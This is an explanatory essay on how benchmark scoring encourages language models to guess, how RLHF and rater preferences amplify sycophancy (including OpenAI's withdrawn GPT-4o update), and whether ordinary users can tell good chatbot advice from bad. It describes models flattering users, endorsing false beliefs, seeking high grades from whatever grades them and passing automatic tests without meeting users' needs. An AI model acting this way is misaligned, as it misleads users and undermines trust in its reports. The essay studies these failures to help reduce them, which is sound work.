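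Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in human exams, and Kalai and colleagues cite work from 1970 on when a recognition machine should decline to answer. Anthropic has reported a "net score" for its models that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, a penalty of L = 1. Kalai and colleagues consider that an improvement on L = 0 but too lenient for some questions and too strict for others. Making up an elevator's load limit does far more harm than making up the meaning of an acronym. Even for the elevator, overstating the limit is worse than understating it, so no single penalty suits every error.

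One proposed remedy is an open rubric, which states the scoring rule in the question itself. A student taking an exam usually knows whether wrong answers lose marks and guesses accordingly. An ordinary test doesn't give a model this information, and a model tuned to score well on tests with no penalty may always guess. With an open rubric, the same model can guess when there is no penalty for errors and abstain when the penalty is high, and a tester can check whether it does both.

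### A consistency check on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues tested whether a simple remedy for hallucination looks better under some scoring rules than others. They used SimpleQA and four then-frontier models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered each question twice, independently, and then compared its two answers. If they agreed, the system gave the first one, and if they disagreed, it abstained.

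The check relies on the idea that invented details tend to change from one attempt to the next, as DeepSeek-V3's three dates for Kalai's birthday did. It can't catch a mistake that the model makes both times.

The check lowered the accuracy of all four models under ordinary scoring, but it lowered the share of questions they answered wrongly much more. That share is each model's accuracy minus its published score at L = 1.

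| Model | Correct, without check | Correct, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

With the check, Gemini 3 Pro gave 10 fewer correct answers and 19 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. Most people asking for advice would accept that trade, but on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers, the model's score falls from 0.71 to 0.61.

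The researchers then repeated the test with the scoring rule written into each question. The check helped all four models at L = 1, L = 3 and L = 9. At L = 1, it raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.46 to 0.55. At L = 0, it raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.73.

The improvement at L = 0 is little evidence about abstention, because the researchers used a different check there. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so the model instead picked the better of its two answers, which shows that two attempts are better than one. At L = 1, the abstention check raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.43 to 0.52 even when the model was not told that errors were penalised.

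Stating the rule changed how the models behaved without the check. At L = 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the question mentioned the penalty, and GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.18. So these models could hold back some of their worse guesses, but they didn't do so by default. They were also still far too confident. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four models had negative scores without the check even though the question stated the penalty, so they did worse than a program that answered "I don't know" to everything.

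The researchers ran the models in February 2026 with default settings, and the developers have since replaced all four. The scoring argument doesn't depend on the choice of models, but the effect might be larger or smaller now.

### How far current models differ

More recent figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Artificial Analysis is an independent firm that compares AI models. It reports accuracy, a net score with L = 1, and what it calls a hallucination rate:

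wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

"Guess rate" would be a clearer name for this metric, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. A lucky guess counts as correct, so the formula excludes it.

Google's models guess far less than their main competitors. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported guessing rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The Google models ran at high effort and the other two at maximum effort, settings that control how much a model reasons before it answers.

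About 21% of the answers Claude Opus 5.5 gave were wrong, even though its guess rate was 50%. Its net score of 48 and that guess rate imply that, out of 100 questions, it answered about 65 correctly and 17 wrongly, and gave no full answer to the other 17 or so. The share of answers that are wrong matters more to someone who has just received an answer, and it can be low even when the guess rate is high. If a model answered 99 out of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the last one, its guess rate would be 100%, but only 1% of its answers would be wrong.

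Artificial Analysis doesn't state GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy in the November article, but ranks it second to Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 79%. So Astra answered between about 12% and 20% of all questions wrong.

The next table shows what the published figures imply for four models, including Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest net score, and what each model would score if errors were penalized more heavily. Because the published figures are rounded, the scores at L = 9 could be off by as much as ten points.

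| Model | Correct | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of answers given | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 | Score at L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 13% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 21% | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4–5% | 7% | 54 | 45 | 18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Claude Fable 5.2 gives wrong answers to about 57% of the questions it doesn't get right, but when the penalty for a wrong answer is L = 1, it is well ahead because it gets many more questions right. At L = 3 it is roughly level with the two Gemini models. At L = 9, Gemini 4 Argon is the best of the four, though it leaves half the questions without a full answer. Which model is "most reliable" therefore depends on the size of the penalty. The calculation holds the models' answers fixed, but a model might abstain more if the question stated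 a penalty of 9.

These rates also depend heavily on the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a guess rate of 15% for Argon in September, on the previous version of the test. A month later, on the revised version, the rate was 4%. GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed, from 51% to 50%. The revision removed questions that had become too easy, so the results are of little use for estimating how often a model is wrong on everyday questions. The test also measures recall, so an assistant that can search the web may do better.

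Companies also use "hallucination rate" for other measurements. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, then 2% later the same day. Astra's 50% on the September test is a share of the questions it didn't answer correctly. It answered 63% correctly, so its wrong answers came to about 19% of all questions, which is still far above 2%. The two figures must come from different questions or different definitions of an error, so a buyer shouldn't compare one company's 2% with another's 11%.

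The wide gap between models is some evidence that developers can choose how much their models guess. Argon was 5 points less accurate than its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on the September test, and Google still launched it. The incentives have also shifted a little since Kalai and colleagues reviewed them. AA-Omniscience is one of nine tests in Artificial Analysis' overall ranking, so wrong guesses now lower a model's score on at least one prominent leaderboard. In a test of legal work, the firm also gives no credit to a document with a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. But a model that submits nothing presumably gets no credit either, so guessing still carries no penalty (L = 0) for a model with no good answer.

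### What abstention costs and who pays

When a model abstains, it withholds some correct answers that would have helped the user. In the SimpleQA experiment, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 37% of questions correctly under ordinary conditions and 46% when the question included an instruction to guess.

However, the withheld answers may not be worth much. When GPT-5-mini had to guess, its correct answers rose by about 6 percentage points and its wrong ones by 56, so only about one in ten of the answers it had withheld was right. A guess with those odds is a poor basis for taking a tablet, but it could be a useful lead for someone who can quickly look it up.

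The September results show that the benefits and drawbacks of abstaining can nearly balance. Argon answered 50% of questions correctly and GPT-6 Astra 63%, but Argon also gave about 11 fewer wrong answers per hundred. At L = 1, their net scores were nearly equal, at 42 and 43, and at any higher penalty Argon scores higher. Comparing two models gives only a rough measure of the effect of abstaining, because they differ in knowledge as well as in how readily they guess.

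Users get fewer answers when an assistant abstains and more false ones when it guesses. They notice when it declines to answer but often can't tell when it is wrong. If users move to whichever assistant answers most often, the provider does better when its assistant guesses than when it abstains, unless legal liability makes the provider pay for errors. The consistency check also uses three calls to the model instead of one, and the provider has to absorb the extra cost or pass it on.

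A model can have a low guess rate without being useful. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on AA-Omniscience, at 8%, but that rate doesn't measure how many questions it answered correctly. Still, small models aren't necessarily worse at recognising their limits. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A model that knows no Māori can easily abstain, while one that knows a little has to work out whether it knows enough to answer.

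### Users don't state a penalty

Open-rubric tests state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, for example three times the credit for a right one. People asking about a rash don't state a penalty. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this objection and accept that ordinary tests are more realistic in this respect. A model could learn to abstain whenever a question mentions penalties and guess whenever it doesn't. Good results on open-rubric tests would then be weak evidence of how the model treats patients and tenants.

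The penalty also depends on who is asking. Suppose a patient asks whether two medicines are safe to take together and will act on the answer. If a correct answer is worth 10 to the patient, a wrong one is worth −30 and no answer is worth 0, then L = 30/10 = 3, and the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Now suppose a pharmacist asks and always checks the answer, and checking counts as a loss of 1. A correct answer is then worth 9 and a wrong one −1. L is 1/9, so an answer is worth having if it is more than 10% likely to be right. A second patient lives next door to a pharmacy and would go there if the assistant abstained, so an abstention is worth, say, 8. A correct answer is worth 2 more than that, and a wrong one 38 less. L is 19, so an answer is worth having only if it is more than 95% likely to be right.

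The numbers are invented, but they show why one threshold can't suit everyone. If the provider sets it at 75%, the pharmacist loses useful leads and the second patient gets some answers that are worse than they could get next door. The example also implies, uncomfortably, that the first patient should accept a riskier answer than the second because the first has nowhere else to ask, and therefore no one to catch a mistake.

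A model usually can't tell these three people apart from the question alone. It could ask, or infer something from the wording. Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests with unstated, context-specific penalties could measure how well models judge the seriousness of an error, though they add that assessing different harms is difficult. In a talk on this work, Santosh Vempala proposed a confidence target that changes with the context. The organization deploying the model could set this target for its users. A hospital that offers a chatbot to patients could put a high penalty for errors in the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and a company that supplies drug information to pharmacists could put in a low one. This wouldn't solve the problem for general-purpose assistants, whose providers don't know who is typing.

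OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, doesn't specify a threshold either. The December 2025 version ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking implies only that L is greater than zero, so the threshold could be 1% or 99%.

An assistant can also give its best guess and label it as one, which leaves the decision to the user. The pharmacist still gets the lead, but the label has to be informative. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, measures how well the confidence a model reports matches its accuracy. A model that got every question wrong and reported 0% confidence each time would score perfectly on that measure. Kalai and colleagues point out that some users disregard low-confidence warnings, and withholding the answer may be safer for them.

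## Where sycophancy comes from and whether it is inherent

Sycophancy comes mostly from post-training. In a 2026 comparison of five model families, four of the base models rarely dropped a right answer because of a misleading hint, but the assistants built from those four often did. Next-token training therefore doesn't produce sycophancy by default the way it produces hallucination, although a base model can already have some of the tendencies that contribute to it.

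There are two rival explanations for sycophancy. One is that models learn to agree from human writing. People on web forums often talk to others who share their views, so a model that imitates them will tend to agree with whoever wrote the previous post. The other is that raters prefer agreeable replies, and post-training on their approval creates the tendency to agree or strengthens a weak one. The difference matters because developers can change what they reward much more easily than how people write.

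### Tests of base models

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), by Ethan Perez and colleagues, provided early support for the first account. They gave models short biographies of users with known views, for example on politics, followed by a multiple-choice question. Large models strongly favoured the answer that matched the user's views. The amount of RLHF made little difference, and models with none were about as sycophantic as the rest. Perez and colleagues thought this unsurprising because pretraining text includes discussions between like-minded people on sites such as Reddit.

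In 2023 a pseudonymous researcher ran one of the same tests on OpenAI's models and got a very different result. The base model davinci agreed with the user 53.7% of the time, when chance would give 50%. A newer base model, davinci-002, scored 53.5%, and larger base models were no more sycophantic than small ones. But two post-trained models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were clearly sycophantic.

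Rewording the end of the prompt changed davinci's score by only three points, so the wording doesn't explain the disagreement with Perez and colleagues. The training text might explain it. A base model will agree more after text that resembles a friendly forum than after text that resembles a quarrel, so it may not have a single rate of sycophancy.

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison across five model families, each with a base model and an assistant of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked the models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue, such as a user saying they think the answer is C. They counted a flip only if the model answered correctly without the cue and switched to the suggested wrong answer with it.

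| Model family | Flips, base model | Flips, assistant | Base as a share of assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 | 1.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 | 1.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 | 3.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 | 152% |

The counts exaggerate the difference if base models answer fewer questions correctly to begin with, because a model has to be right before it can flip. For OLMo 2, Gupta and colleagues also report flips as a share of the questions the model could answer. That rate was 5.3% for the base model and 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from sample replies.

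That jump came before any training on human preferences, so the approval account does not easily explain it. One possible explanation is that the model could have picked up sycophancy from an older one that learned it from raters, since sample replies often come from existing chatbots. But Gupta and colleagues tested the intermediate stages in only one model family, OLMo 2.

Only one of the seven cues was an opinion stated by the user. Other cues, such as irrelevant facts, worked examples with wrong answers and a fake earlier reply by the model itself, also misled the assistants. Post-training seems to make models rely more on hints of every kind, which is a plausible side effect of teaching them to follow instructions.

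Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the base models' internal activity distinguished prompts on which the assistant changed its answer from those on which it didn't. After controlling for question difficulty, they found only a weak signal. It was clearest for the user's stated opinion, so a base model may encode that opinion without it affecting the model's answer. All these tests used single-letter answers with no written reasoning, and the pattern may differ in longer replies.

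*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports results that seem to contradict this. Seven models answered four-option questions from the MMLU exam after the user had stated a wrong answer. The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average, and none did so less than 46.6% of the time. Three of the seven (OPT, Falcon and Pythia) are base models.

However, Wang and colleagues count every time the model chooses the user's answer, including on questions it would have got wrong anyway, which Gupta and colleagues leave out. Older base models of this size do little better than chance on MMLU, so they have few right answers to give up, and the user's opinion may be the only clue in the prompt. A base model could easily copy the user's answer when it has none of its own and still rarely give up a right one.

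Wang and colleagues also traced how a user's opinion takes effect inside the assistant model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. At each layer, they read off which answer the model would give if it stopped there. Up to about layer 10, no answer was strongly favored. Between layers 16 and 19, the leading answer became the right one if the user had given no opinion, or the user's wrong answer if the user had stated one. Changing the activity at these critical layers reduced sycophancy, so they help cause it. When the user had stated a wrong answer, the right one never took a clear lead, so it is slightly misleading to say it was "overridden".

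Presenting the user as a beginner or a professor changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model. A sensible person would give the professor's opinion more weight, so the agreement looks more like a reflex than a judgement about evidence.

Qwen 2.5 shows why newer base models are a poor test of the imitation account. Its base model flipped more often than its assistant, but Qwen's developers had used earlier chat models to filter the pretraining text and write some of it. Web text collected since 2023 also contains a lot of chatbot output. If RLHF made early chatbots sycophantic, a later base model could learn sycophancy from their replies before undergoing RLHF itself. Next-token training would then be the immediate cause, but the sycophancy would have originated in another model's RLHF. Gupta and colleagues say that their comparison can't settle whether this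 happened with Qwen. Chatbot text should make base models look more sycophantic, though, so it can't easily explain why the other four base models flipped so rarely.

### What raters prefer

The best-known evidence that raters reward agreement comes from Anthropic's 2023 study. The researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and how well they matched the user's beliefs, then fitted a statistical model to predict which reply the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, but no single feature changed the probability of a reply being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

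They also collected 266 misconceptions and compared persuasive replies endorsing each one with replies correcting it. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. This probably reflects, in part, a preference for replies with explanations, because a correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply. For the hardest misconceptions, though, the sycophantic reply still scored higher than the explained correction 45% of the time.

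Human raters also did better on easy misconceptions than on hard ones. They weren't the users who held the misconceptions, so nobody was flattering them. They had no internet access and sometimes couldn't tell which reply was right, which put them in much the same position as users who later receive answers they can't check.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how agreeable replies were in three sets of human preference data, and whether the user's claim was valid, to separate deserved agreement from undeserved. In HH-RLHF, the dataset that Anthropic had analysed, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on replies, and 1.5 points in Community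 Alignment, which researchers built from the choices of annotators in five countries.

Much of this agreement was deserved. In HH-RLHF, the gap in favour of agreement was 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim and only 3.4 when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal one. For invalid claims of that kind, the gap was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. People's taste for flattery therefore depends on who does the rating and what they are rating, so it isn't something every developer has to inherit.

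### How optimisation amplifies agreement

Even a mild preference among raters can change a model a great deal. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. They begin with a model that gives reply y to prompt x with probability π₀(y | x). They call this the base policy, but it is simply the model before reward training and may already be a fine-tuned assistant. Training then looks for a new model π that maximises

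average reward − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the old model, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model's replies have moved. A larger β makes the penalty smaller, so β represents the pressure to earn reward. The best possible solution is

π_β(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)) / Z

where r is the reward and Z is the average of exp(βr) over the old model's replies, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training thus multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor that grows with its reward.

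Now let A be 1 if a reply endorses a false belief stated or implied in the prompt, and 0 if it doesn't. The average of A is the rate of sycophancy. Under the new model it is E[A · exp(βr)]/Z, with the expectation taken over the old model's replies. Subtracting the old rate, E[A], gives

change in sycophancy = Cov(A, exp(βr)) / Z

When agreeing replies tend to have larger values of exp(βr) than correcting ones, the covariance is positive and optimisation raises sycophancy. Optimisation lowers sycophancy if correcting replies tend to have the larger values.

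Take a case in which the reward depends only on agreement, so that an agreeing reply earns 1 and a correction earns 0. The model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time before training, and β is 1, which gives the KL penalty a weight of 1 too. Then Z is 0.3e + 0.7, or about 1.52. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (e − 1), or about 0.36. Dividing gives a rise of 24 percentage points, so the new rate is about 54%. The solution above gives the same answer directly:

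0.3e / (0.3e + 0.7) ≈ 0.54

The next table applies this formula to other starting rates and pressures.

| Agreement before training | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 60% |
| 30% | 54% | 76% | 98% |

Strong pressure from the reward can make rare agreement common, but in this idealised setting it can't create agreement where there was none. Both accounts of sycophancy could therefore be partly right, with earlier training producing occasional agreement and the reward making it more frequent. In real training, what a model learns on one prompt also affects its answers to others, so agreement could appear even where the table shows zero.

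More pressure can reduce sycophancy, because rare replies with very high rewards come to dominate. Suppose agreeing replies still get a reward of 1, while nine in ten corrections get 0 and the tenth gets 3, so corrections average only 0.3. From a starting rate of 30%, agreement rises to 34% at β = 0.5 but falls to 7% at β = 2, where the high-reward corrections make up most replies. Comparing average rewards therefore reliably predicts whether agreement will rise or fall only when the pressure is weak.

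### From raters to rewards

Optimisation amplifies a bias in the reward, and Shapira and colleagues trace that bias to the raters. Reward models commonly rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the difference between two replies' rewards determines how often raters prefer one to the other. If they prefer the first with probability P, then

r(first) − r(second) = ln( P / (1 − P) )

The reward gap of 1 in the worked case corresponds to raters choosing the agreeing reply over the correcting one 73% of the time. In HH-RLHF, when two replies differed in agreeableness, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. That figure includes cases where the user was right, but if raters favoured false agreement to the same extent, the gap would be about 0.36. The rate in the worked case would then rise from 30% to only 38% at β = 1, but to more than 70% at β = 5.

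Real replies vary, so Shapira and colleagues average ln(P/(1 − P)) over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting reply, where P is the probability that the agreeing reply wins. When this average is positive, the learned reward favours agreement, and weak optimisation makes the model more sycophantic. The average can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. If nine in ten agreeing replies beat corrections 60% of the time and the tenth wins only 1% of the time, agreement wins 54% of comparisons, but the average is slightly negative because ln(P/(1 − P)) is so far below zero for the tenth reply.

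These results assume unlimited comparisons and, in their simplest form, a reward model that fits those comparisons perfectly. A second theorem allows for a poor fit if the raters' bias is large enough compared with the error.

Raters may favour agreement because it sounds supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared mistakes are common, reward models should be more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply. Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own questions, and its large gap for invalid moral claims fits the conjecture, but its overall gap is a little smaller than HH-RLHF's.

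To find out how common biased rewards are, they took questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They gave the model different instructions for the two sets, so some of the difference in scores may reflect an encouraging tone rather than agreement itself.

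They then had a different model write N replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, which supports the theory's main prediction. Most prompts in the test pushed the model towards correction. The model was more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

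A reward that favours agreement on some prompts and correction on others would help explain Anthropic's mixed results from 2023. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when the researchers used the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 replies, some kinds of sycophancy declined. The model was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning, which again suggests that earlier training stages contribute.

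### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

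The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

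The covariance result shows how a small change in the mix of rewards could do this. Suppose the primary reward scores a correction 1 point above an agreeing reply, and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores the agreeing reply 2 points above the correction. The combined reward favours agreement once the ratings carry more than a third of the weight. These numbers are invented because OpenAI hasn't published the real ones.

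OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well. It had used user approval both to train the model and to judge the result, so the trial was unlikely to reveal sycophancy.

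This is good evidence that post-training can make a widely used assistant much more sycophantic, and that a developer can reverse the change within days. It doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish measurements of how sycophantic either version was.

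### Automated graders and user profiles

Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. Claude's instructions for "social harmony" had the judge reward replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

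They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with 20 such sets of instructions and with 20 that favoured the opposite values. After 1,000 steps, the models rewarded for the original values agreed when they shouldn't have 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the others. The gap had been 0.3 points after 10 steps, so training widened it. But the effect is small, and the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions.

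A model might also learn to please whatever grades it, whether or not the grader is a person. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a test for this. If a model learns that its grader likes a certain style of code and then adopts the style, it may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users like the style too. To tell these apart, the researchers trained models on invented documents in which the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted another, so a model that then followed the grader would be seeking reward.

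The test doesn't measure sycophancy itself, but a model that seeks high grades may flatter users if their approval determines the grade. If automatic tests determine the grade, the same tendency could instead produce code that passes them without doing what the user needs.

Giving a model information about the user can increase agreement without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to invite undeserved agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. It rose in every model, by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement. The users were synthetic, so the figures don't measure how often this happens to real people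 whose assistants store information about them.

### Reducing sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief. They derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement:

λ = max{ 0, (1/β) · ln(m₁/m₀) }

Here m₁ is the average of exp(βr) among the old model's agreeing replies, and m₀ is the average among its correcting replies. In the worked case, m₁ is e and m₀ is 1, so λ is 1. Both kinds of reply then get a reward of 0, and the rate of agreement stays at 30%. This penalty only prevents an increase, so a developer who wanted less sycophancy than the old model had would need a larger one. Setting λ = 2 would bring the rate down to about 14%.

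They prove that this correction changes the trained model as little as possible, but they haven't tested it in training. Their experiments examine the bias in rewards and its effects. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in 2024 by subtracting a similar agreement signal when choosing among replies.

To apply the penalty, a developer must know which of the user's beliefs are false and detect when a reply endorses them, even if only by implication. This is feasible for trivia, but for a tenant's reading of a lease, someone would first have to establish what the law says. Penalizing all agreement would also discourage the model from confirming a correct reading.

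Better reward models would help too. Anthropic instructed a model to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 replies to each of the hardest misconceptions and selected the reply that a reward model scored highest. With Claude 2's reward model, the selected reply was sycophantic about 75% of the time. With a hypothetical reward model that always scored truthful replies highest, it was sycophantic about 25% of the time. Truthful replies were therefore often available, but Claude 2's reward model scored sycophantic ones higher. Adding a user's request for truthful answers to the reward model's input improved the selection somewhat.

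Another approach is to change the model's internal activity while it answers. Gupta and colleagues subtracted the pattern associated with following a misleading cue. This restored the right answer in 7–20% of the cases where the cue had flipped it, while preserving at least 90% of the answers that had withstood the cue. But one adjustment may not work for every kind of sycophancy. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that agreement on facts and agreement on opinions have fairly similar internal representations in Gemma 3 12B but more distinct ones in Llama 3.1 8B.

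Further post-training appears more promising. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents devised training methods and data to reduce ten measurable faults in small open models, including sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced the faults they targeted and largely preserved general ability. They also worked on a test that the agents hadn't trained for and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they beat methods that 28 experienced researchers had each spent up to eight hours designing. However, the agents could only work on faults that existing tests measured, and OpenAI had no such test for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update.

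Existing assistants also differ widely. When given no user profile, the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested gave undeserved agreement at rates from 0.18% to 47.88%. The lowest rate, about six of the 3,298 messages, is hard to reconcile with the idea that every useful language model must be sycophantic. That rate is inexact, because the automated grader disagreed with human judges on about 8% of items in a separate check.

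A low rate of agreement with false claims isn't sufficient evidence of good judgement, because a model that contradicted everyone would have one too. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* points out that training a model to maintain its position can also make it ignore good evidence. Developers therefore need to test their remedies on users who are right as well as users who are wrong.

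## Whether ordinary users can tell good advice from bad

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose sensibly between two experts who disagree. The novice doesn't know enough to judge the answers and has to judge the experts instead. Goldman thought this was difficult but often possible. A novice can consider the arguments each expert gives, whether other experts agree, what qualified people think of each one, whether either has a stake in the answer, and how often each has been right before.

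Someone asking a chatbot about a headache usually has a harder time telling good advice from bad than someone with several advisers, because nobody is there to contradict the chatbot.

### Goldman's evidence applied to a chatbot

A novice who can't follow an expert's argument can still watch how the expert deals with objections. Goldman accepted this as some evidence of knowledge, but he warned against relying on quick, smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can give those too. A chatbot's replies are always quick and smooth, and a sycophantic chatbot may also accept a bad objection, so a user learns little by arguing with it.

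A chatbot's stated confidence is also a poor guide to whether its advice is good. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) asked the chatbots how urgently people with various psychiatric conditions needed care and how confident they were in each answer. The chatbots reported high confidence 95.6% of the time, including in all 23 emergencies where they recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately.

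Users can look for agreement among experts by asking a second chatbot. Goldman argued that agreement adds little when the others would have agreed whatever the truth was, as a guru's followers would. Two chatbots trained on much the same web text may share a mistake, and two sycophantic ones may agree only because the user asked both the same leading question. Comparing answers does help with invented details, as the consistency check on SimpleQA suggests.

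Goldman thought an expert's track record might be the novice's best evidence. People who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. Chatbot users can similarly check answers about recipes and capital cities, but accuracy on common questions is weak evidence of accuracy on a rare drug interaction, which the training text may barely mention.

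Exam results and published error rates cover harder questions and come from people better able to judge the answers. But exam questions are complete and well written, while a patient has to decide what to tell the chatbot and what to do with its reply.

### The Oxford trial

The most direct evidence on whether people can tell good advice from bad comes from a randomised trial led by researchers at Oxford. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who develops a severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions to consider.

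Participants read up to two scenarios as if they were the patient. They chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before answering) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the control group used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

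The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table compares how the models performed alone with what they mentioned in conversation with participants.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one in conversation | Chose the right course of action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

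Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but participants who used them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group, which did not use the chatbots, did better, at 47%, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*. Its members were also more likely to name a condition from the doctors' list of serious ones.

The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action. About 43% of all responses were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

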